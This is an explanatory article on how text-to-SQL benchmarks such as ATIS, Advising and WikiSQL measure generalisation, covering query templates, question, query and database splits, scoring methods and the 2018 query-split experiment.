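# How text-to-SQL benchmarks measure generalisation: single-domain data, single-table schemas and repeated queries

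## Text-to-SQL and what a test set can show

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, so that people who do not know SQL can get answers from a database. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Chen and Zhang, 2022) gives the example question "What are the major cities in the state of Kansas?" Most research systems learn the task from a training set of questions paired with correct queries. Researchers then score the system on a test set, a second collection kept out of training. How much researchers can learn from the score depends on how the test set differs from the training set, and this difference has varied a good deal between text-to-SQL datasets.

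### A small database

A relational database stores its data in tables. According to PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page in the manual of one such database system, a table is a named collection of rows, and all the rows of a table have the same named columns. Suppose that a university keeps three tables. The first, `professor`, has one row for each member of the teaching staff:

| professor_id | name | department |
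|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | History |
| 2 | Okafor | Biology |
| 3 | Lindqvist | Biology |

The second, `course`, lists what they teach:

| course_id | title | professor_id |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Medieval Europe | 1 |
| 102 | Modern Europe | 1 |
| 103 | Genetics | 2 |
| 104 | Ecology | 3 |

The third, `meeting`, holds the timetable, in which Ecology does not yet have a slot:

| course_id | day |
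|---|---|
| 101 | Monday |
| 102 | Friday |
| 103 | Friday |

The `professor_id` column in `course` links each course to its teacher, and the `course_id` column in `meeting` links each slot to a course. Columns that link tables in this way are called foreign keys. The tables, their columns and the links between them make up the schema. The rows are not part of it, so hiring a fourth professor changes the data but not the schema. Real schemas are larger. Even the sample university database that accompanies the textbook *Database System Concepts* has further tables for departments, prerequisites, time slots and advisors. In one version, the table that links students to their courses has 30,000 rows.

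A SQL query describes the rows and columns to return and leaves the database system to work out how to find them. For the question "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" a correct query is:

```sql
SELECT course.title
FROM course JOIN professor ON course.professor_id = professor.professor_id
WHERE professor.name = 'Smith'
```

The first line names the column to return. The second matches each course with the professor who has the same number, an operation called a join. The third keeps only the rows where the professor's name is Smith. The result is Medieval Europe and Modern Europe. The question doesn't mention a professor number, so a system can only get the join from the schema. *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Qin, Hui and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the task with two inputs, a question *Q* and a schema *S* = ⟨*T*, *C*⟩ made up of tables *T* and columns *C*, and one output,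 a query *Y*.

### Query templates and SQL patterns

If one replaces the value `'Smith'` with a placeholder and leaves the rest alone, the result is a query template:

```sql
SELECT course.title
FROM course JOIN professor ON course.professor_id = professor.professor_id
WHERE professor.name = [name]
```

This one template also serves for questions about Okafor and Lindqvist. Replacing the table and column names as well leaves only the structure, the SQL pattern:

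```sql
SELECT [table].[column]
FROM [table] JOIN [table] ON [table].[column] = [table].[column]
WHERE [table].[column] = [value]
```

The question "What courses meet on Fridays?" needs a different template, because the day is in the `meeting` table:

```sql
SELECT course.title
FROM course JOIN meeting ON course.course_id = meeting.course_id
WHERE meeting.day = 'Friday'
```

*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) counts the patterns in a dataset as a measure of how varied its queries are. In a dataset on US geography, for example, a query about rivers in Florida and a query about cities in Alabama share one pattern because they have the same structure, though their templates differ. A dataset can therefore be large and contain many templates but still have little variety of structure.

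### Three ways for a test question to be new

If a system's training set contains the Smith question and the Friday question, each with its query, a test question may be new to the system only in its wording. "Which classes is Smith giving?" has the same query as the Smith question, so the system only has to recognise that the two questions mean the same thing. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues point out that if every test query also appears in training, the task is classification, which means picking the right item from a known list. Different names make the task slightly harder. For "Which classes is Okafor giving?", the system has to pick a query template and copy the right name into it.

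A test question may also need a new query on the known database. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues argue that a system that has trained on the Smith question and the Friday question should be prepared for "What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays?" The query is:

```sql
SELECT course.title
FROM course
JOIN professor ON course.professor_id = professor.professor_id
JOIN meeting ON course.course_id = meeting.course_id
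WHERE professor.name = 'Smith' AND meeting.day = 'Friday'
```

It returns Modern Europe. A system that can only choose among stored templates will fail here, since neither template has both conditions. Each condition and each join occurred in training, and only the combination is new. The ability to handle such cases is called compositional generalisation. Other new queries need elements that did not occur in training. For example, "How many professors work in Biology?" needs a counting function and the `department` column, which neither training query uses.

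Finally, the database itself may be new. Suppose another system was trained on an airline's database and a hospital's, and is then tested on the university's. Even "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" is a new problem for this system, because it has to work out from the schema that `professor_id` in the `course` table records who teaches each course. The structure of the query may still be familiar, since a question about the hospital's database, such as "Which wards does Dr Lee run?", could well have the same SQL pattern.

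*Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) draws similar distinctions for question answering over knowledge bases, which store facts as a network of linked entities. It describes three levels of generalisation. At the lowest level, the test questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. At the compositional level, every schema item in the test query occurred in training, but the query as a whole did not. At the zero-shot level, at least one item is missing from the training data. The paper treats variation in wording separately, as something that can make a question harder at any level. It defines the zero-shot level by unseen schema items and functions, whereas text-to-SQL researchers usually define it by unseen databases. The question about Biology professors would therefore count as zero-shot in this scheme, although its database appears in the training data.

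### Dividing the data

Which kinds of novelty end up in a test set depends on the unit that researchers keep together when they divide a dataset.

| Division | Unit that falls in one part only | Novelty guaranteed in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Question split | A question-query pair | New wording, or the old wording with a new value |
| Query split | A query template with all its questions | A new query |
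| Database split | A database with all its questions | A new database |

A question split does not ensure that any test question needs a new query. For example, it allows the Smith question to go into training and "What courses does Professor Okafor teach?" into the test. Some test questions may happen to need a new query, but the overall score does not separate them from the rest.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues introduced the query split in 2018. It replaces the values in all queries with placeholders, groups the queries that are then identical, and randomly assigns each group, with all its questions, to the training set, the test set or a development set for tuning the system. The Smith and Okafor questions therefore stay together. The Smith and Friday questions may still be separated because their templates differ, so a query split does not guarantee that a test query has a new SQL pattern.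 It also does not guarantee that the parts of a test query appear in the training set. A wrong answer may mean that the system could not recombine parts from its training data, or that the data never included the column in question. Later researchers designed splits that hold out combinations of parts while keeping the parts themselves in training.

A database split assigns each database as a whole to either training or testing. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) was the first large dataset to combine such a split with databases of several tables. Because templates keep their table and column names, a test template will nearly always be new too, but its pattern need not be. The split also guarantees only that the test databases are not the training databases, and their schemas may still be similar. If a dataset contained databases for two universities with almost the same tables, one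 could be used for training and the other for testing, and the second would still count as unseen.

### Deciding whether a query is right

A score also depends on how one compares the system's query with the reference query, the one that the makers of the dataset supply. Exact match counts a query as right if the two are equal. For *N* test questions with reference queries *Q*ᵢ and predicted queries *P*ᵢ, the definition in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of methods that use large language models, amounts to

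EM = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 𝟙[*P*ᵢ = *Q*ᵢ],

where 𝟙 is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Comparing queries as strings of text can easily produce false negatives (correct queries marked wrong). In the query for Smith's Friday courses, putting the day condition before the name condition changes the string but cannot change the result. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) give a similar example in *Seq2SQL*, using a question about males older than 18. Yu and colleagues removed this problem by comparing queries clause by clause and ignoring the order inside each clause.

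Other differences remain after that repair. A query for the courses without a slot in the timetable can take all course numbers `EXCEPT` those in `meeting`, or select the courses whose number is `NOT IN` that table. Both return course 104 on the university's data, but a clause-by-clause match treats them as different. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, found that across the predictions of 21 systems on Spider, clause-by-clause matching rejected correct queries in 2.6% of cases on average, and in 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

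A false positive is a wrong query marked as correct. Comparing whole strings produces none if the reference query is correct, since identical strings are the same query. The clause-by-clause comparison of Yu and colleagues does produce them, because it ignores values. For example, a query for Okafor's courses would count as a correct answer to the question about Smith.

Execution accuracy counts a predicted query *P* as correct when it returns the same table as the reference query *Q* on database *D*, written *P*(*D*) = *Q*(*D*). Both orders of the Friday conditions pass, and so do `EXCEPT` and `NOT IN`. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) describes execution accuracy as the dominant way to evaluate on benchmarks.

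Its false positives come from coincidences in the data. Suppose a system answers the Smith question with the condition `professor.department = 'History'`. The query is wrong, but Smith is the only history professor at this university, so it returns the right two courses. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) adds that sparse test data make the problem worse, because many different wrong queries return an empty table and pass whenever the correct result is also empty.

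Execution accuracy also produces false negatives. If a question asks for course titles and the system returns the course numbers as well, the answer contains everything requested but scores zero because its table differs from the reference table. *SQLMorph* (2026) criticises execution accuracy for penalising harmless extra columns as severely as real errors. Some questions also don't specify the form of the answer. *Know Your Context Bank* (Li, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking what share of orders customers returned for a refund, where 0.42 and 42 are both reasonable answers.

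In 2020, Zhong, Yu and Klein proposed running the predicted and reference queries on a test suite, a small set of generated databases that distinguish the reference query from slightly altered versions of it. A prediction is accepted only if the two queries return the same results on every database. By this standard, execution accuracy on Spider's original databases was on average 6.5 percentage points too high for the 21 systems evaluated.

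Many benchmarks nevertheless kept using one fixed database. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) tested ten systems that had done well on BIRD, a widely used benchmark, by searching for small databases on which the predicted and reference queries give different results. Measured accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2%. Sometimes the reference query was wrong. One was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal blood value, but its condition excluded only one of the two normal readings. On BIRD's own data it returned the same date of birth as a correct query, so the mistake had gone unnoticed. Exact match and execution accuracy both depend on the reference query, so its errors affect both measures.

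### The problem

A better method of comparing queries makes a score more accurate, but it does not change how much the test questions differ from the training data. A system that stored every template from its training set, and only chose one and filled in the names, could get every answer right on a question split of the university's data under any of these scoring methods. It would get none right on a query split. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for current systems, which often work from a stock of checked example queries. They say that benchmarks do not control how much a test question differs from those examples, so a system that has memorised them can score the same as one that has learned from them. A score is evidence only about the kind of novelty that the test contains. High accuracy on reworded questions does not show whether a system can write a query it has never seen,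 and success with new queries on a familiar database does not show how it would perform on an unfamiliar one.

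## Datasets up to 2017: one domain with repeated queries, or one table per question

Until 2017, text-to-SQL datasets usually covered a single domain, such as flights or restaurants, and contained a single database. Their queries could be long and complicated, but they were few, and in several datasets many questions shared a query template. WikiSQL, which Zhong and colleagues released in 2017, has far more questions, drawn from over 24,000 tables, but each question concerns only one table and every query has the same simple form.

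### Flights and US geography

ATIS (Air Travel Information System), the oldest of the single-domain datasets, was created for speech research. Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, in *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*, describe how they collected the first part at Texas Instruments in 1990. They gave each participant a travel problem, such as picking a city for a family reunion and finding flights there for relatives with different tastes. The participant spoke questions into a microphone and read the answers on a screen. Two people in another room, called wizards, played the part of the computer. One typed out each question. The other used a special command language to produce a SQL query, ran it on data from the Official Airline Guide, and sent back the result, typically after about 20 seconds.

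In eight weeks, 41 sessions produced 1,041 utterances. The organisers judged 740 of them suitable for scoring and set aside those that were ambiguous, unanswerable, badly formed or dependent on an earlier question. They also wrote rules for interpreting vague requests, such as counting a flight with a snack as a flight with a meal. A system can't work out such a rule from the schema, so it has to learn it from examples in this dataset.

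Five research sites later extended the collection. Dahl, Bates and colleagues report in *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task* that the database grew from 11 cities to 46 and from 765 flights to 23,457. By then, speech systems had taken over most of the wizards' work. This made the data cheaper and more realistic but also more repetitive, because users sometimes repeated an utterance many times when the system failed to process it properly. The version that text-to-SQL researchers use has 5,280 questions.

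GeoQuery dates from 1996 and covers US geography. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, used it to train a program called Chill, which learned to turn new sentences into database queries from examples of sentences paired with queries. The resulting system outperformed an existing hand-written one. The original queries are in Prolog, a logic programming language, and other researchers later wrote SQL versions.

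### Smaller datasets and Advising

Several smaller datasets followed, and Finegan-Dollak and colleagues describe where the questions came from. Restaurants, which goes back to work by Lappoon Tang and Raymond Mooney in 2000, contains users' questions about restaurants, their food and their locations. For Scholar (2017), users asked about academic publications, a system generated the SQL, and the users judged whether the output was correct.

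Fei Li and H. V. Jagadish made Academic in 2014 by listing every logical query that people could express on the search page of Microsoft Academic Search, a website for finding papers, and writing a sentence to match each one. All the sentences begin with "return me", so the wording varies little. For IMDB and Yelp (2017), which cover films and local businesses, the questions came from the makers' colleagues. These colleagues knew what kind of information each database contained but had not seen its schema, so they could not copy the column names into their questions.

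Finegan-Dollak and colleagues published Advising, the last dataset of this kind, in 2018. Its database combines real course information from the University of Michigan with invented student records. Some questions came from a department's Facebook page, and computer science students wrote the rest by imagining what they might ask an academic adviser. The researchers wrote the SQL by hand. At least two annotators scored each question-query pair for accuracy and for helpfulness, meaning whether the answer gave the information the asker was probably looking for. The team repaired or removed pairs with low scores.

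To enlarge the dataset, they then collected paraphrases of each question. Next, they marked the names of courses, departments and instructors, and replaced them with random others of the same type in both the question and its query. A question about who is teaching EECS 123 next semester could become "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" with no further work on the SQL.

### Why the queries repeat

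In a question-query pair, the query takes more work to write than the question. Its author has to know SQL, understand the schema and check that the result answers the question. Paraphrasing a question only requires knowing the language it is written in, and the existing query can be reused unchanged. If ten people reword one question, the dataset gains ten pairs without anyone writing a new query. Yu and colleagues say that the older datasets have about four to ten paraphrases per query because researchers needed more examples to train neural networks than they had queries.

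This explanation fits Advising well but ATIS less well, because the ATIS questions came from people solving travel problems, and travellers with similar problems ask for similar things. The effect on a test set is the same for both datasets. The table gives the counts by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, with WikiSQL for comparison. The last column shows how many questions share the dataset's most common SQL pattern.

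| Dataset | Questions | Unique query templates | Questions per template | SQL patterns | Questions with the commonest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 4,570 | 211 | 21.7 | 174 | 90 |
| ATIS | 5,280 | 947 | 5.6 | 751 | 870 |
| GeoQuery | 877 | 246 | 3.6 | 98 | 327 |
| Restaurants | 378 | 23 | 16.4 | 17 | 81 |
| Scholar | 817 | 193 | 4.2 | 146 | 71 |
| Academic | 196 | 185 | 1.1 | 92 | 12 |
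| IMDB | 131 | 89 | 1.5 | 52 | 21 |
| Yelp | 128 | 110 | 1.2 | 89 | 11 |
| WikiSQL | 80,654 | 77,840 | 1.0 | 488 | 42,816 |

Advising has almost as many questions as ATIS but less than a quarter as many templates. Academic, IMDB and Yelp, which came from database researchers, have little repetition but are very small.

Other papers give different figures for the same datasets, often because they count different things. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues count templates, not full queries. They also found 141 groups of equivalent questions in ATIS, affecting 380 queries, where the SQL differed only because annotators had written it in different ways. By their method, Restaurants has 23 queries. Yu and colleagues list 378, the same as the number of questions, so they seem to have counted one query per question without merging repeats. *UNITE* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 18 text-to-SQL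 datasets, also reports 23 queries in Restaurants, and its version has 309 examples but only 125 distinct questions.

Zhong and colleagues give the size of ATIS as 5,871, while the table has 5,280. The larger number also appears in Amazon Web Services' *ATIS* (2021), a translation of the data into six other languages. There it refers to spoken utterances from two rounds of collection, so it is not a count of questions with SQL queries. For Advising, Yu and colleagues give 15% fewer questions than the table (3,898) but about the same number of queries (208).

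### The chance that a test query is new

The ratio of questions to templates determines how much a random question split can test. Suppose that researchers divide Advising at random and put 80% of the questions into training. The template of a given test question is new only if all the other questions with that template have also stayed out of training. If the template has *k* questions and the training share is *p*, the probability of this is

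(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1).

An average template in Advising has about 22 questions, so with *p* = 0.8 the probability is 0.2^21, or about 2 in 10^15.

Templates are not all typical, however. If a template has only one question and that question lands in the test set, the template is certain to be new. To allow for this, let *N* be the total number of questions and *k*ᵢ the number for template *i*. The expected share of test questions with a new template is then approximately

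(1/*N*) Σᵢ *k*ᵢ · 0.2^(*k*ᵢ − 1).

A template with one question adds 1 to the sum, a template with two adds 0.4, a template with three adds 0.12, and templates with more questions add less. The sum therefore cannot exceed the number of templates. For Advising, the share is at most 211/4,570, or 4.6%. The true figure must be lower, since this bound assumes that every template has only one question. The same reasoning gives at most 6% for Restaurants and 28% for GeoQuery.

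Finegan-Dollak and colleagues calculated what share of test questions a system could answer if it always chose the right template from the training set, where there was one, and filled in every value correctly. On question splits, the share was 100% for Advising and Restaurants, 84% for Scholar, 78% for GeoQuery and 69% for ATIS. It was only 11% for Academic, because nearly every question there has its own template. The bound for a random split would suggest at least 82% for ATIS, but the customary ATIS split comes from an earlier version of the dataset, so it need not resemble a new random split.

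A system could thus score high on Advising or Restaurants just by choosing among known templates, while a high score on ATIS would require some new queries. Another limit of all these datasets is that they use the same database for training and testing. According to Yu and colleagues, most systems for them did not take the schema as an input. A system that only ever works with one database can learn from examples which words go with which columns, and what to return when a question leaves this open, for instance whether a request for courses calls for titles or numbers. Neither kind of knowledge helps with a different database.

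### How Zhong and colleagues made WikiSQL

WikiSQL addressed the small size of earlier datasets and their reliance on one database. Zhong and colleagues started with tables that other researchers had extracted from Wikipedia. They kept only tables with at least five rows and five columns, and rejected those with empty column headings, uneven rows, very long cells or rows of mostly similar cells. They also deleted the last row of each table because it often contains totals.

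For each remaining table, a program generated six random queries. It picked a column to return, sometimes applied a function such as a count, and added conditions with values from the table. It kept only queries that returned something and dropped any condition that didn't change the result. A template then turned each query into a crude English question.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, did the rest of the work. One worker saw the first four rows of the table and reworded the crude questions in natural English. Two others checked whether the new wording meant the same as the original. The researchers kept a paraphrase if at least one of the two approved it and it differed from the crude question by more than ten single-character edits. The finished dataset has 80,654 questions over 24,241 tables, about 3.3 per table. Later papers report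 that it contains more than 26,500 databases.

Crowd workers paraphrased WikiSQL's machine-generated questions to make them sound natural. Advising also used crowdsourced paraphrases, but for a different purpose. WikiSQL has roughly one question per query, and because no one had to write any SQL, it could be about fifteen times the size of ATIS.

Zhong and colleagues then assigned each table, with all its questions, at random to the training, development or test set. The three sets have 56,355, 8,421 and 15,878 questions. Each table serves as its own small database, so this is a database split, made a year before Spider. A system for WikiSQL needs the column names as input because the test tables do not appear in the training set.

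### One form of query

All WikiSQL queries fit this form, in which the aggregate is optional:

```sql
SELECT [aggregate] [column]
FROM [table]
WHERE [column] [operator] [value]
  AND [column] [operator] [value] ...
```

An aggregate is a function that turns many values into one. The program that generated the queries used `COUNT`, and for columns of numbers also `MAX` and `MIN`. The operator is `=` or, for numbers, `>` or `<`. Zhong and colleagues give an example from a table of players picked by Canadian football teams. For "How many CFL teams are from York College?", the query counts the entries in the team column where the college is York and returns 2.

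The queries have no joins, no grouping or sorting of rows, and no queries inside other queries. The university database question "How many professors work in Biology?" would fit because it needs only the `professor` table, but the question about Professor Smith's courses would not, since professors' names and course titles are in different tables.

Queries of this form can differ in structure only through the aggregate, the number of conditions, their operators and whether they use the same column more than once. WikiSQL therefore has only 488 SQL patterns, compared with 751 for the much smaller ATIS. Lan and colleagues count 556 in their version, which still leaves WikiSQL with fewer patterns than ATIS. The most common pattern, which selects one column under one equality condition, covers 42,816 questions, or 53% of the dataset.

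Later systems relied on the fixed form of the queries. In *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization*, Hwang, Yim and colleagues (2019) split the task into six predictions: the column to return, the aggregate, the number of conditions, and the column, operator and value of each condition. Their system, SQLova, therefore doesn't have to predict the structure of the query. When they replaced this design with a general one that writes the query word by word, exact match on the test set fell from 80.7% to 56.4%, though both versions used the same pretrained language model, BERT. Much of SQLova's accuracy thus depended on having the form of the queries built in.

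### From 59.4% to above 90%

Zhong and colleagues tested WikiSQL with their own neural network, Seq2SQL, which also uses the fixed form and has separate parts for the aggregate, the column and the conditions. They trained the conditions part by reinforcement learning. Seq2SQL tried out queries and received a reward of +1 for a query with the right result, a penalty of −1 for a valid query with the wrong result and a penalty of −2 for an invalid query.

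Its execution accuracy on the test set was 59.4%. An existing system that wrote queries word by word reached 35.9% after being adapted to read the column names. Restricting the output to words from the question, the column names and the SQL vocabulary raised this to 53.3%. Dividing the query into parts raised it to 57.1%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.3 percentage points.

Accuracy then rose quickly. The table shows execution accuracy on the test set for some of the systems that followed.

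| System | Year | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2SQL | 2017 | 59.4 |
| SQLNet | 2017 | 68.0 |
| Coarse2Fine | 2018 | 78.5 |
| SQLova | 2019 | 86.2 |
| SQLova with execution guidance | 2019 | 89.6 |
| MC-SQL | 2021 | 89.4 |

By 2023, Lan and colleagues could cite an earlier result of 92.7%.

Execution guidance, which added 3.4 points to SQLova's score, runs candidate queries while the system is still choosing among them and discards any that fail or return nothing. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Table Content for Zero-shot Text-to-SQL with Meta-Learning*, left out all results that used it because it assumes that a correct query always returns something. Real users also ask about rows that don't exist. The assumption holds in WikiSQL because Zhong and colleagues removed every query with an empty result when they made the dataset. Part of the gain from execution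 guidance may therefore reflect how they generated the queries, and we have no reason to expect the full gain in practice.

### Wrong labels and human accuracy

Hwang and colleagues also checked by hand a random 100 of the 1,533 development-set questions for which SQLova's query differed from the reference query. In 49 cases the reference query was wrong, and in 41 of those SQLova's query was right. Another 26 questions had no single correct query that a system could find, usually because the column names did not contain the necessary information. The reference was right and SQLova was wrong in only the remaining 25.

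If the sample is representative, about 750 of the 8,421 development questions (9%) have a wrong reference query. The researchers did not sample the questions on which SQLova and the reference agreed, so there could be more among those.

Of the 49 errors, 45 were in the aggregate function. One question is "How many millions of U.S. viewers watched the episode 'Buzzkill'?" The reference query counts the matching entries and returns 1, so SQLova was marked wrong for returning the entry itself, 13.13. The mistake arose because the program that generated the query applied a count to a column of viewing figures, which made little sense, and the worker who reworded the program's crude question turned it into a sensible one with a different meaning.

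To measure human accuracy, the researchers gave 1,551 test questions to 246 crowd workers, who looked up or calculated each answer from the table. The workers were right 88.3% of the time. SQLova scored 91.0% on the same questions with execution guidance, which Hwang and colleagues called better than human performance. Without the guidance it scored 86.8%, below the workers, so the claim depends on execution guidance, whose key assumption WikiSQL guarantees. The workers also had a different task, since they wrote no SQL. Unlike SQLova, they tended to apply only one condition when a question joined two with "and", because in ordinary language people often use "and" where a database would need "or".

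Hwang and colleagues concluded that an accuracy near 90% was probably close to the limit for systems that cannot see the tables' contents. Later scores went somewhat higher, but so many references are faulty that differences of one or two points near the top are weak evidence of which system writes better queries.

### New tables with familiar columns

The rule that each table belongs to one set only was meant to test systems on new schemas. However, *Zero-shot Text-to-SQL Learning with Auxiliary Task* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 70% of the test questions concern a table with the same column names as a training table. For example, Wikipedia has separate pages for different football teams, but each page may record the matches in a table with the same columns. Only 5,201 of the 15,878 test questions have a schema that is absent from training, while 1,623 have schemas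 that occur more than 500 times in the training data.

Chang and colleagues found that accuracy on the conditions dropped markedly for unseen schemas, where 28% of the column names never occur in training. Chen and colleagues later compared exact match on the full test set with that on unseen schemas alone. The table's column for seen schemas is calculated from their figures and the number of questions in each group.

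| System | Full test set (%) | Seen schemas (%) | Unseen schemas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLova, smaller version | 79.7 | 83.1 | 72.8 |
| MC-SQL | 83.7 | 85.3 | 80.5 |

SQLova is about ten points less accurate on unseen schemas than on seen ones, a gap that its overall score doesn't show. The gap is about half as large for MC-SQL, which Chen and colleagues built for unfamiliar tables. MC-SQL searches the table's cells for words from the question. If "son" appears in both the question and a cell under "Relationship to Monarch", the match suggests that the query needs that column, even though the column's name doesn't contain the word. Without access to the cells, MC-SQL's accuracy on unseen schemas fell to 73.6%, hardly better than SQLova's.

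Even on unseen schemas, the wording of WikiSQL's questions makes the task easier. Lan and colleagues calculated that the questions mention 76% of the columns used in the queries, compared with 23% in their version of GeoQuery and none in their version of ATIS. This is probably because crowd workers were rewording questions that a program had built from the column names. A system can therefore find many columns by matching words, which would often fail with questions from people who had never seen the schema.

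### Varied structure or new schemas

The two designs have almost opposite strengths. The single-domain datasets contain the kind of queries that real tasks require. An ATIS query refers to 6.4 tables on average, counting repeats, and one refers to 32. In GeoQuery, about two thirds of the queries contain another query. But all the test questions are about a database used in training, and in the datasets with the most repetition, nearly all of them also have a query template that appears in the training data. In WikiSQL, every test table is new and about a third of the test questions have a new schema, but the query structure is nearly always one that appears thousands of times in the training data.

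A good result on WikiSQL therefore shows that a system can match a question to the columns of a single table, and the result on unseen schemas is the better evidence for this. Neither WikiSQL nor a question split of Advising tests whether a system can work out which tables to join in an unfamiliar schema.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommended testing on several datasets, including some with joins and nested queries. This guards against a system that can only fill in WikiSQL's fixed form, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers normally trained a separate copy for each single-domain dataset. One copy could learn the ATIS templates and another could learn to match questions to Wikipedia columns, and both could score well without writing a complex query for a new database. Testing that ability requires databases the system wasn't trained on, and in 2020 researchers adapted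 several of the small datasets for this purpose.

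## The 2018 experiment that kept test queries out of training

In a 2018 ACL paper, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested how far repeated queries had raised the scores of text-to-SQL systems. They ran the same systems on eight datasets using both a question split and their new query split, which kept test queries out of training. Under the query split, one neural network's accuracy fell from 70% to 0% on Advising and from 100% to 4% on Restaurants.

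### Building a query split

The poster by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues gives an example from GeoQuery. Under a question split, "How many people are there in Iowa?" can be in the training set while "How many people live in Utah?" is in the test set. Both have the same query apart from the name of the state:

```sql
SELECT population FROM state WHERE state_name = [state]
```

To keep such questions together, a program has to detect that their queries share a template. It can do this by comparing text, but only if the same query is always written the same way, so most of the work went into cleaning the data.

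The researchers first standardised the SQL. A program put the columns, tables and conditions of each query in alphabetical order, gave the tables uniform short names, and made capitals and spacing consistent. Automatic and manual checks confirmed that the queries kept their meaning. Without this step, two annotators' versions of one query could count as two templates, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. The researchers also fixed errors, including 30 ATIS queries that mixed `AND` and `OR` ambiguously.

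Standardising queries does not reveal when two with different structures answer the same question. The researchers therefore grouped equivalent questions by hand, and a second person inspected every group and ran its queries. Besides the 141 groups in ATIS, they found 60 in Scholar, affecting 152 queries, and 17 in GeoQuery, affecting 39. When a group had several valid queries, they kept them all in the published data but used only the first in the experiment.

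The team then masked the values. A program collected the text and numbers that each query compared with a column and matched them to words in the question. ATIS queries use `AA` for American Airlines and `1400` for 2pm, so the team compiled dictionaries of such pairs. The program flagged unclear cases, such as names that could refer to either a city or an airport, for people to resolve. Many of these cases turned out to be mistakes in the data. Some questions asked for papers from 2015 but their queries had no condition on the date, and in other cases "more than 5" had become `> 4`.

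After masking, the researchers grouped identical queries and assigned the groups at random, regardless of how many questions each contained. The test sets therefore differ in size between the two splits. Scholar's test set has 218 questions under the question split and 315 under the query split. For the much smaller Academic, IMDB, Restaurants and Yelp datasets, the researchers divided each dataset into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the others. Restaurants has only 23 templates, so each of its parts contains about two.

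### A baseline that cannot write a new query

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a deliberately limited system to find out how much it could achieve through repetition alone. It collects every template in the training set. For each new question, it predicts which template to use and which words of the question belong in the template's slots. Given "Flight from Denver to Boston", it should label Denver as the first city and Boston as the second, choose the template for flights between two cities, and copy the names into it.

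A small neural network makes both predictions. It reads the question in both directions, labels each word as irrelevant or as the filler of a particular slot, and chooses the template from what it has computed at the two ends of the question. The predictions need not agree, so the network can label two cities but choose a template with a slot for only one.

This baseline could only use stored templates, so it scored 0 on every query split. On question splits it reached 80% on Advising, 95% on Restaurants, 57% on GeoQuery, 52% on Scholar and 46% on ATIS. The best of the other systems got 70% on Advising's question split, so a test on that split alone would have suggested that the baseline was the best system available.

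All five scores were below the 69% to 100% that perfect choices would have given. On IMDB and Yelp, the baseline scored 0% and 1%, while perfect choices would have given 47% and 25%. Choosing and filling templates is therefore not trivial. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues stress that a question split can still be a hard test even though a system can pass much of it without composing anything.

### Accuracy on the two splits

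The other five systems were neural networks that build a query piece by piece, so they could in principle write queries with new templates. Three of them read the question and produce the query one word at a time. The second of these adds attention, which lets the network weigh the words of the question differently at each step. The third, the copying model, can also copy a word directly from the question into the query, which helps with names that did not occur in training. Of the two systems taken from earlier work, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata's from 2016 builds the output as a tree, and the 2017 system by Srinivasan Iyer and colleagues enlarges its training set with automatic paraphrases.

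The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent. The last column has the highest score any of the systems reached on the query split.

| Dataset | Template baseline, question split | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split | Best system, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 80 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| ATIS | 46 | 51 | 32 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 57 | 71 | 20 | 40 |
| Restaurants | 95 | 100 | 4 | 11 |
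| Scholar | 52 | 59 | 5 | 6 |
| Academic | 0 | 81 | 74 | 74 |
| IMDB | 0 | 26 | 9 | 9 |
| Yelp | 1 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

The copying model lost accuracy on every dataset, from 7 percentage points on Academic to 96 on Restaurants. Among the five repetitive datasets, ATIS was the hardest for the model under the question split but the easiest under the query split.

The choice of split can change which system scores higher. On GeoQuery's question split, the copying model scored 71% and the system from Iyer and colleagues scored 66%. On the query split, Iyer and colleagues' system scored 40%, twice the copying model's score. Someone who used the question-split results to choose a system for writing new queries about US geography would have picked the wrong one.

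### What the copying model wrote instead

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues then sorted the copying model's outputs on four datasets. An output could be correct, or have the right template with a wrong value, or repeat a different template from the dataset, or match no template at all. These are the counts for the query split:

| Dataset | Test questions | Correct | Right template, wrong value | Wrong template from the dataset | No matching template |
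|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 705 | 5 | 0 | 675 | 25 |
| ATIS | 347 | 111 | 6 | 68 | 162 |
| GeoQuery | 182 | 56 | 0 | 84 | 42 |
| Scholar | 315 | 17 | 0 | 94 | 204 |

On Advising, 675 of the 705 outputs (96%) reproduced a known template that was wrong for the question, compared with 43 of 501 under the question split. The copying model could write new queries, but on Advising it behaved almost exactly like the template baseline.

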